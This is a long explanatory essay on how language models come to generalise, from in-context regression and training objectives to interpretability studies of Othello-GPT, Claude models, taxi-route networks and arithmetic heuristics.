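The coefficients w₁ to w₈ define the task. A transformer saw up to 16 examples of inputs and outputs that followed the same rule, and it had to predict each output from the examples before it. It never saw the coefficients, so it had to work out the rule by in-context learning. (The sequences contained numbers instead of words, and the loss was the squared error of each prediction.)

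Raventós and colleagues varied the number of different rules in the training data up to about a million, while keeping the total number of training sequences the same. They then tested each transformer on new rules and compared it with two ideal predictors.

One ideal predictor knows only the training tasks. It averages their coefficients, giving more weight to the tasks that fit the examples so far. If a task's squared errors on those examples add up to E, its weight is proportional to

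exp(−E / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. A task that fits perfectly therefore counts about 7.4 times as much as one with a total squared error of 1. No predictor can have a lower expected loss on the training tasks. The other ideal predictor uses ridge regression, a standard statistical method, which allows for every possible set of coefficients and is the best possible predictor on new tasks.

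With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the predictor based only on those tasks, excellent on them and poor on new ones. With more training tasks, it began to do much better than that predictor on new tasks, and with enough training tasks it came close to ridge regression.

The researchers found that the effect of further training reversed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, more examples of each task made the transformer more like the predictor that knows only the training tasks. Above it, more examples made the transformer more like ridge regression, even though no tasks were added.

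This result complicates the multitask argument, according to which a predictor with the lowest possible loss must have learned every task in the data. Here the predictor with the lowest possible training loss is the narrow one, and the transformer learned to solve new tasks only when its loss stayed above that minimum. So the objective and the data can't fully explain its generality, and something about the network or the training procedure must favour the general method once there are enough tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that penalising large weights during training reduced the number of tasks needed, which suggests that a bias toward simpler solutions is part of the explanation.

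The researchers tested whether the transformer did well on new tasks only because it had stored its thousands of training tasks inexactly, and the blurred versions happened to cover the new ones. They blurred the narrow predictor's coefficients by whatever amount most improved its results on new tasks, and the transformer still did better.

The threshold also grew slowly, from roughly 16,000 tasks with eight coefficients to 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of coefficients. A model therefore doesn't need training tasks that cover the whole space.

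But every new task was another linear regression, drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied how widely the training tasks were spread. It trained transformers on tasks whose coefficient vectors lay within a set angle of a fixed direction, then tested them on vectors pointing the opposite way. The transformers succeeded only when that angle was at least about 120 degrees (180 would include every direction). A huge number of similar tasks may therefore be less useful than a smaller number of varied ones.

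Later work has reproduced the basic transition. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found it in several synthetic settings, including one that involved drawing balls from urns. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that it persisted when the training tasks had more structure and that it didn't depend on which tasks the researchers used for testing.

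### Is there a threshold in language?

Looking for a threshold in ordinary text is harder because, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how to divide such text into tasks and count them. A page that explains a recipe in two languages might contain one task or a dozen.

The closest equivalent, *Only-IF* (2024), trained models on explicit instructions to apply a rule. Training sets with more distinct instructions had fewer examples of each. Models trained on more than 1,000 distinct instructions followed new ones well, even with very few examples of each. In a harder version, where the model also had to recognise when a rule didn't apply and do nothing, about 400 instructions were enough, even though most of the training examples required no action. These instructions are much simpler than most requests to a chatbot, so we can't infer much from these numbers about how much variety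 a general assistant needs.

*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) measures diversity by linguistic categories rather than by number of tasks. It discusses a 2024 study by Misra and Mahowald of phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which break the usual rule that "a" goes with a singular noun. Models that had never seen this construction could still learn something about it from related ones. The paper suggests that this depended more on how similar the constructions were than on how varied they were. If so, a model may handle a new kind of text because its training data contained something close to it, which is a more modest form of generality than solving new regression problems.

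Variety can also slow learning at first. *Facts in Stats* (2025) tested how well small transformers learned facts that appeared in more or fewer contexts. After 3,000 training steps, a moderate amount of variety worked best. Models trained on highly varied data started out less accurate but eventually overtook those trained on data with little variety. A developer who stopped training early could wrongly conclude that varied data were worse.

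### The same text with a different objective

Next-token prediction is only one way to learn from text. By the chain rule, we can build up the probability of a text in any order. For a text of two tokens,

P(x₁, x₂) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) = P(x₂) × P(x₁ | x₂)

A next-token predictor learns only the first version. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained a model called LLaDA that learns both. The training program hides a random selection of the tokens in a text, anywhere from very few to all of them, and LLaDA predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on either side. If a text has n tokens and l of them are hidden, one form of its loss is

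(n / l) × (sum of the losses on the hidden tokens)

averaged over every value of l from 1 to n. This works out to be the total loss we would expect if the tokens were revealed one at a time in random order. LLaDA is therefore still learning to predict text, but with no preferred direction.

To answer a question, LLaDA starts with an answer in which every token is hidden and predicts all the tokens at once. It keeps the predictions to which it assigns the highest probability, hides the rest again and repeats the process.

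The best test of the objective comes from Nie and colleagues, who trained LLaDA and next-token models on the same data. The versions with a billion weights also had the same design. Across six varied tests, the two kinds of model improved at a similar overall rate with more computing power. LLaDA did better on exam questions and school mathematics but worse on a test of physical common sense, though that gap narrowed with scale.

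The researchers lacked the resources to train a next-token version of their largest model, which had 8 billion weights, so they compared that model with Meta's LLaMA3 8B. The table gives scores in percent before post-training.

| Test | LLaDA 8B | LLaMA3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 65.9 | 65.4 |
| Varied reasoning problems (BBH) | 49.8 | 57.6 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 74.4 | 80.6 |
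| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 70.7 | 53.1 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 33.5 | 34.2 |
| Exam questions in Chinese (CMMLU) | 69.9 | 50.7 |

We can't conclude much from the individual differences, because LLaMA3 learned from 15 trillion tokens and LLaDA from 2.3 trillion. Nie and colleagues also think LLaDA's strengths in mathematics and Chinese probably come from its training data. But both models can do a similarly wide range of tasks, so left-to-right prediction isn't necessary for that range.

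The order in which a model predicts tokens does affect particular skills. Because LLaDA learns to predict earlier tokens from later ones, it should suffer less from the reversal curse. Nie and colleagues gave models a line from a famous Chinese poem and asked for either the next line or the previous one. GPT-4o got the next line right 83% of the time and the previous line 34% of the time. LLaDA scored 49% and 42%. Its scores were closer together mainly because it was much worse at giving the next line. Qwen2.5 7B got the previous line right 38% of the time, so LLaDA's advantage over it was small.

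A newer version does better. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about the same size on 12 trillion tokens. Before post-training, it averaged 63.9% on eight tests, against 63.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, which was trained on 18 trillion tokens. After post-training, it scored well below Qwen on a different set of tests, 67.1% against 77.1%. The researchers attribute this gap largely to Qwen's additional reinforcement learning, which is plausible, but they haven't yet tried that on their own model. Both models are small and dated by current standards, so we don't know whether masked training would match next-token prediction at the largest scales.

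Other comparisons suggest that the objective affects how efficiently a model learns from its data. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained one model of each kind on the same 50 million tokens of simple stories. The next-token model learned faster but began to overfit after 14,000 steps, fitting the training stories at the expense of new ones. The masked model was still improving at 20,000 steps. It made more grammatical mistakes but wrote more varied stories, whereas 99.8% of the next-token model's stories began with the same word. The experiment was tiny, but *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a more systematic study. Next-token models led at first, but masked models overtook them when trained many times on the same limited text.

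A smaller change is to keep the left-to-right order but predict several tokens ahead, which also helped models learn the star-graph task. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, added separate output layers to a shared network so that, at each position, the model predicted each of the next few tokens. Their models with 13 billion weights solved 12% more problems on one programming test and 17% more on another than comparable next-token models. The benefit grew with model size. This usefully improved a skill that next-token models already had, but did not add a new kind of breadth.

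### When the data spell out the steps

Even a very simple network can learn a complicated task if the training text includes the intermediate steps. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves this for linear predictors, which score each possible next token by adding up a separate contribution from each earlier token, then choose the token with the highest score.

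Linear predictors are normally very limited. For example, they can't compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. A linear rule outputs 1 when a weighted sum of the bits passes some cutoff. To compute exclusive or, the sum must pass the cutoff when either bit alone is 1, but not when both are 0. Any weights that do this also make the sum pass when both bits are 1, where the right answer is 0.

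The problem disappears if the predictor can write down one intermediate token. Let it first write a, which is 1 only if both bits are 1, and then the answer y:

a = 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5, otherwise 0

y = 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2a ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0

Linear rules applied in sequence can compute exclusive or. Any computation that a computer can do efficiently breaks down into a manageable number of such steps. Malach proved that for any such computation, there is a set of training texts from which a linear next-token predictor can efficiently learn to approximate it. The texts include the result of every step, so the predictor has to learn only simple rules.

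Malach trained a simple network with 775 million weights, and without the attention mechanism that transformers use, to multiply two four-digit numbers. The training examples included the full working for each multiplication. The network got 96.9% of new problems exactly right, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4 at the time.

Malach concludes that much of the power of language models comes from next-token training and not from the design of the network. His theorem supports the claim about design better than the claim about training. It shows that a suitable dataset exists for each function, but the proof obtains that dataset by running a program that already computes the function and recording its steps. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in producing the data. Malach notes that if some program could achieve artificial general intelligence, a simple predictor could in theory learn it from the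 right data, but we would already need that program to produce the data by the proof's method.

The theorem implies that the training method is universal, not that any one predictor is general. Given the right text, the method can produce a system for any one of these functions. A predictor trained on written-out multiplication can multiply, just as Karvonen's model can play chess.

Malach measures how much text this takes by length complexity, the minimum number of intermediate tokens needed to compute a function. One of his examples is parity, the task of saying whether the number of 1s in some unknown subset of n bits is odd or even. Without intermediate tokens, learning methods like those used for neural networks can need on the order of 2ⁿ steps. With intermediate tokens, a linear predictor can learn parity, and the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of n. If the text leaves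 out some of the working, the network has to learn bigger steps of reasoning, and the difficulty of learning can grow exponentially with the size of the step. Ordinary text leaves out a lot of working, such as the physics professor's silent thinking.

### Can a narrow skill need broad training?

The missing steps can also come from other, easier tasks in the training data, rather than from the same text as the final answer. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested this with another parity problem, using networks that classified strings of bits rather than predicting tokens. The networks had four simple tasks, each of which was to compute the parity of a different group of four bits, and a fifth task, which was to compute the parity of all 16 bits.

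With a limit of two billion examples, 27 of 40 networks learned the fifth task when the training data contained all five tasks in equal proportion, and none did when it contained only the fifth. The networks trained on all five tasks probably learned the four small parities first and then combined them, which is much easier than finding the right 16 bits all at once.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that when tasks share some structure, models learn that structure first and then learn what is distinctive about each task much faster.

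If many real skills are like this, a developer who wants only an expert programmer may have to train a generalist first. But Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. Karvonen's chess model is another counterexample, since it learned a complicated skill from chess games alone. Those games may contain their own easier tasks, such as recapturing a piece, so the training data may need a range of difficulty rather than a range of subjects.

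In the same paper, Michaud and colleagues also tried to make a general model narrow. They removed parts of Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, then trained the rest on Python code. For a given size and amount of data, this gave a lower loss on Python than training a new model from scratch. The general model had evidently learned things useful for Python, though its earlier training gave it a head start. Surprisingly, after enough retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least important for Python. The researchers didn't check what else the smaller models could still do, so we don't know how narrow those models had become.

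### What the objective contributes

The breadth comes from the objective as well as the data, because broad data produce a broad system only if the objective depends on most of what the data contain. Suppose we trained a model on the same web pages as GPT-2, but only to name the language of each page. The text would be just as varied, but training would not push the model to learn arithmetic or follow a plot, because neither would lower its loss.

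Next-token prediction doesn't require anyone to label the text. As Malach points out, every token is both a label for the tokens before it and an input for predicting the tokens after it. A trillion tokens of text thus provide about a trillion training examples. By contrast, Raventós and colleagues note that collections of instructions with example answers are expensive to make and cover only a few domains. Next-token prediction also doesn't require developers to list tasks, so a model can learn tasks they never thought of.

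Next-token prediction contributes to a model's breadth because it can use any text without labels, but other objectives can do the same. LLaDA is trained with a different objective that also needs no labels, and it is similarly broad. The advantage is shared by the wider family of objectives that hide part of a text and train the model to predict it.

The reply is also limited because an objective that works on any text doesn't ensure that the text is varied. It can be applied to a trillion tokens of chess as easily as to a trillion tokens of web pages. In the regression experiments, when the number of tasks was below the threshold, adding more data without adding more tasks made the transformer worse at new tasks. Developers who use next-token prediction without choosing tasks still have to choose the text, as Radford and colleagues did when they collected varied web pages for GPT-2.

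## What do trained models compute when they predict the next token?

The training objective doesn't determine how a model arrives at its probabilities. To find out whether a network adds 17 and 25 or recalls the sum from its training text, researchers can examine the numbers it computes on the way to its answer.

Researchers call the numbers a model computes while processing a text its activations. These differ for every text, while the model's weights stay the same after training. A transformer keeps a list of activations for each token. The list starts as little more than a code for the token. Each layer then adds information to it, some of which comes from the lists of earlier tokens. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the final version. In the largest GPT-2, each list contains 1,600 numbers and passes through 48 layers.

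### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to estimate some quantity from a model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results:

estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The h's are the activations, and the researchers choose the w's and b to fit examples where they know the right answer. If the probe is also accurate on new examples, the activations contain information about the quantity.

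Even if a probe can extract information from a model's activations, the model may not use that information. A flexible enough probe could work out a chess position itself from activations that merely record the moves. Researchers can reduce this risk by using simple probes and checking that the same probe fails on an untrained network. But even a simple probe might find information that has no effect on the output. To test for an effect, researchers can change the activations that encode the information and see whether the output changes.

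The equivalent test for a model is an intervention. The researcher leaves the text alone, changes some activations while the model is running, and checks whether the output changes as it should if the model relies on them. For example, if u_A is the typical pattern of activations for one value of a quantity and u_B is the pattern for another, the researcher can replace the activations h with

h − u_A + u_B

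Any large enough disturbance will change the output somehow, so an intervention is convincing only if it produces a specific change that random disturbances of the same size don't. Karvonen's adjustment to the chess model met this standard by making the model play better after a strange opening.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a grid of 64 squares. Each move flips any line of opposing discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, so a disc can change colour many times in a game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from a list of only the squares played so far. Othello-GPT learned to give legal moves almost every time, although its training data did not include the rules or show the board.

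The model might have learned which moves tend to follow others, or it might have learned to keep track of the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the evidence for the second explanation to finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the game in progress. By the standard above, we would also want to change the model's internal representation of the board and see whether its predicted next move changes.

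Li and colleagues trained a nonlinear probe that could read the state of the board from the network's activations with high accuracy. When they altered the activations to match a different board, the network's predictions changed accordingly. But linear probes gave poor results, which left open whether the nonlinear probe was computing part of the board state itself.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why linear probes had done poorly. Li and colleagues had trained their probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, but the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). To work out a disc's colour, a probe must combine this with whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white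 is to move. This is the "exclusive or" problem again, which no linear rule can solve. Linear probes worked well when trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and the researchers could control the predicted moves by simply adding and subtracting activations.

The result doesn't depend on one particular network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) found that a linear probe succeeded even on a network with a single layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models of different designs on the game and concluded that all had learned the layout of the board. But Nanda and colleagues found hints that the network they studied has several separate ways of predicting legal moves near the end of a game, so its representation of the board may not fully explain its play.

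Othello-GPT therefore has a world model, in the sense that it internally represents the state of the game and uses that representation to predict. It is also extremely narrow, since it can only list Othello moves. So evidence of a world model isn't evidence of generality.

### Intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Commercial language models are much harder to study, partly because nobody knows in advance which quantities to look for. Individual neurons are little help because most take part in many unrelated computations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes another approach, applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million "features". Each feature is active only occasionally, often when the text involves a recognisable concept,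 such as Texas. The researchers traced which features activated which others on a given prompt, then tested their explanation by intervening in the original model.

In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active and, together with features for capitals, led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the model was using a step that it never wrote down. Alongside this route, the model also used a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", which looks like the kind of association that critics describe.

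In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same internal features were active in all three languages. The researchers then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. They had to make the synonym features six times as strong as normal for this to work. It is hard to explain these results by which words tend to occur together, because the three prompts share no content words.

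The best-known example is a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, so the model was representing possible rhymes before it wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Suppressing it at any other token did not change the final word.

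The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. For example, when they inserted "green" after a line about the moon's gentle light, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

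Next-token training can reward this kind of planning, even though each loss concerns a single token. When a transformer predicts "rabbit", it can use the activations from the line break, so training adjusts the earlier computation to lower the later loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan worried that correct intermediate text can remove the need to plan, but the couplet shows that it doesn't always. However, planning one line ahead is far simpler than planning the plot of a novel. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also gone through post-training, so we can't tell from this experiment alone how much of the planning came from next-token prediction.

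Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those cases, they believe they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They identified planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the method missed some plans or because the model doesn't always make one. The experiments are good evidence that the model sometimes computes in this way, but they don't establish how often.

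### Counting characters

Much of the text in training data has lines of limited width, so predicting it well requires predicting line breaks. If a line can hold w characters, c have been used and the next word needs ℓ, including its space, the line should break when

c + ℓ > w

A language model receives tokens of varying lengths rather than characters, and the text doesn't state the line width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in the right place.

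The model adds up the lengths of the tokens in the line so far. It represents the total with several activations that change together as the count increases, rather than with one activation that rises with the count. Together they trace out a curve, with different features active along different stretches of it. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, brain cells that are active when an animal is in a particular location. Attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, then "twist" the curve so that the model can compare the count with the width of the line.

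A simplified version with only two activations shows why rotating a curve is useful. Suppose the model stores the count c as a point on a circle, (cos ac, sin ac), where a is a small fixed angle per character, and stores the width w in the same way. Multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results gives

cos ac × cos aw + sin ac × sin aw = cos a(w − c)

which is largest when the line is exactly full. If a head first rotates the count forward by k characters, the result becomes cos a(w − c − k), which is largest when k characters remain. A few comparisons with different values of k are enough to measure the space left on the line, and the model can then check whether the next word fits.

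Word co-occurrence doesn't explain this computation, because whether a line should break depends on its total length and not on which words are in it. The skill is also very specialised. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* tested publicly available models on the same task and found that size alone doesn't determine how well they do it.

### Words that a model could say

In July 2026, Gurnee and other Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for activations that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer, they measured how a small change in its activations, h, affects the final activations at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts to get a table of numbers,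 J:

J = average of (change in final activations / change in h)

Multiplying h by J estimates what h will contribute to the final activations. The model's own last step then turns this estimate into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This method is called the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table like J. It produces a list of words that the model is in a position to say, though it may never say them.

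One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They also repeated the rhyming experiment with a similar swap. A model that was going to end a line with "coming fight" wrote "morning light" when they swapped "fight" for "light", so the planned word again affected the word before it.

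On 50 factual questions that required an unstated intermediate step, an exchange of this kind produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This is evidence against the possibility that the pattern for "ant" simply contains some of the pattern for "6", because replacing "spider" with "ant" should then take effect at the same depth as replacing "8" with "6".

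Different computations can also share these patterns. Exchanging "France" for "China" in the same way changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such exchanges worked in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, possibly because the model does simple arithmetic elsewhere or represents numbers in a way the lens doesn't capture.

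The paper shows that researchers can read information from a model that the model isn't using for the task at hand. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages. When the passage was Spanish, the lens showed the word "Spanish" whatever the task was. They then replaced this internal representation of "Spanish" with "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. A researcher with only a probe would have found the same information in both cases and might have assumed that it played the same role.

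Line breaks gave a similar result. When the model continued a passage and broke its lines in the right places, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties had no effect on the breaks. When someone asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model apparently tracks line length for line breaks without using the numbers that the lens can show.

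The researchers also removed the ten strongest patterns of this kind at each token, except those for words the model was already about to say. At the strongest setting, accuracy on the questions with an intermediate step fell almost to zero. The model could still judge sentiment and answer multiple-choice exam questions about as well as before, and its predictions of ordinary text changed much less. So Sonnet 4.5 needs these patterns for some tokens but can predict most text without them. This fits the earlier point that a good average loss doesn't show how a model handles the few tokens that require reasoning.

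The researchers acknowledge that the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and that it captures the underlying structure only approximately. The word "workspace" in the title comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses the comparison with the brain, but answering that question wouldn't tell us how many tasks a model can do.

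### Taxi routes and an incoherent map

Other experiments suggest that a model can predict almost perfectly without a good model of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each set of directions started with codes for the origin and destination, followed by moves such as "N", "NW" and "E". The transformers had to predict the next move and never saw the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

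One set of rides used the shortest route between each pair of points, another used routes that would be shortest if the streets had slightly different lengths, and the third used random walks. On new journeys, the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A probe could also usually identify which intersection the taxi had reached.

Vafa and colleagues argue that these are weak tests of whether a network has learned the map. They illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it doesn't track the board. Almost every position allows the same next moves, so a single move rarely distinguishes one position from another.

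Longer sequences can distinguish them. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination also have the same legal continuations, so Vafa and colleagues checked whether the networks accepted the same continuations after both. They also added detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen move with a random legal one. The table gives the results in percent. The last four columns show how many routes were valid when detours replaced the given share of moves.

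| Training rides | Next move legal | Location read by probe | Same-place test | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100 | 91 | 10 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest routes, altered street lengths | 100 | 92 | 5 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

(The scores for legal moves are rounded, and no network was perfect.)

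The researchers also drew the street map that each network's routes implied. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A few wrong moves don't fully explain these flaws, because when the researchers added random errors to real routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's.

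They found a similar pattern in Othello. A network trained on championship games often failed to treat two openings that led to the same position as equivalent, and it failed immediately when the researchers forced unexpected moves. A network trained on artificially generated games did well on both tests. The probes had not revealed this difference. The evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board is therefore strongest for the version trained on varied games, just as the taxi network trained on the most varied rides had learned the most about the streets.

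### A better map than the routes suggest

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk network and concluded that its wrong turns came mostly from losing track of its position on the map rather than from errors in the map itself.

The network had a distinct pattern of activations for nearly every intersection. These patterns were enough to identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. In 89% of cases, a probe could also predict which intersection a move would lead to, so the network had information about streets as well as intersections.

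To test whether the network used this information, the researchers subtracted the pattern for the taxi's actual intersection and added the pattern for another one next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network predicted the move that would reach the destination from the new position. It never did so without the change, and did so only 8% of the time with patterns for random intersections. The researchers also found activations that encode the direction of the destination. When they removed these, the network still made legal moves but had great trouble reaching distant destinations.

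Beckmann and colleagues say the mistakes happen because the network stores more than 4,500 intersections in 1,600 activations, so the intersections' patterns have to overlap. Normally, the pattern for the correct intersection is strong enough to stand out. When a ride has already been long but is still far from its destination, that pattern weakens and the overlapping patterns interfere more, so the network may choose a move that is legal at a different intersection. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map.

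The network limits the harm from confusing intersections by using similar patterns for those that allow the same next moves. If it confuses two of these, its next move will still be legal. Next-token training directly rewards this arrangement because it scores the next move. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller network through training and found that it learned which moves were legal before it learned to tell individual intersections apart.

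As a final test, they strengthened the pattern for the correct intersection throughout each ride. The share of rides with only legal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the share that succeeded despite frequent, deliberately unhelpful detours rose from 63% to 72%. The score on the same-place test rose from 0.52 to 0.69, where 1 would be perfect. These improvements support their explanation, but many failures remain, so strengthening the pattern doesn't fix everything. Losing track of position is also a real flaw in the model, even if its map is accurate.

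The defence is much weaker for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues could identify the taxi's position with 90% accuracy at only 13% of intersections for the network trained on shortest routes and 17% for the one trained with altered street lengths. Both networks had learned to head towards the destination without learning much of the map. All three networks were trained to predict the next token, so the objective alone doesn't determine whether a network learns a good map.

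Beckmann and colleagues also argue that the random-walk network meets two conditions philosophers have proposed for representation. Its internal structure matches that of the streets, and it uses that match to choose its moves. This is a reasonable account of representation, but Bender and Koller meant something else by meaning. Their octopus could build the same kind of map after overhearing enough taxi directions and still be unable to recognise Broadway on seeing it.

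### Predicting orbits without Newton

Kepler described the paths of the planets before Newton explained them by a force. By Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Newton could derive Kepler's laws from his own, and he could also explain motions that Kepler's laws don't cover.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer trained to predict planets' paths would make the same step. It predicted new paths accurately. The researchers then trained it further on a different task and examined how it extrapolated. A model that had organised its knowledge around Newtonian mechanics should tend to treat two situations alike when they have the same masses, positions and velocities. The transformer showed little of this tendency.

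When researchers trained the transformer further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and the law changed depending on which part of the data they used. They concluded that the transformer had learned rules of thumb that each work for some cases, rather than a single compact theory.

This is strong evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require the deepest available explanation. The loss depended on the paths, and a model can predict those without representing forces, as Kepler did. It is weaker evidence about what the transformer represented, because the test measures what the transformer learns from further training. The transformer might have contained an accurate description of each orbit that didn't help it calculate forces.

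Networks can find Newton's law of gravitation under other conditions. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) recovered the formula from the observed motions of the Sun, planets and moons. But the researchers had built Newton's second and third laws into the network, along with the assumption that gravity acts equally in all directions, and they say the result depended on this. Sutskever's claim that predicting text requires understanding the reality behind it therefore needs qualifying, because prediction rewards whatever regularities lower the loss, and these may differ from the laws a scientist would want.

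### Bags of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". On this view, many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result in a certain range or with certain final digits, and each makes some answers more likely. The model gets the right answer when that answer receives the most support overall, and no single part of the model carries out a general procedure for addition.

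Lindsey and colleagues found something similar when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, and another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute the last digit, 5. Together, these give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model didn't describe this process. It described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools and found in many texts.

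This bag of heuristics is more general than memorization. A model that memorized sums would need to store an answer for each of the 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, while a table for adding final digits needs only 100 entries. If the rough estimate is always less than five away from the true sum, combining it with the right final digit gives the correct answer for every pair, including pairs that never appeared in training. The method can fail when the estimate is further off, so it is less reliable than the school method. Its errors will tend to be multiples of ten.

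The model also uses the same parts in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical observations, where it helped to predict when a measurement would end. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

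These findings count against the strong version of Bender's mechanism claim, that a model only stitches together words that tend to occur together. A defender could reply, probably correctly, that the link from "spider" to "8" is itself an association learned from text. But the model had to work out "spider" first, and it could use the result in a further step. A system that combines learned associations through unstated intermediate results can answer questions whose wording it has never seen. The claim is more plausible as a description of some of what models do, such as the direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin".

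The same findings give much less support to the idea that models reason in a unified or human way. A model often uses several methods at once, and a method that works on familiar examples may fail on unusual ones. In a test with three people and three seats, Vafa and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined where everyone sat. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the test shows why success at a task is not enough to identify the method used.

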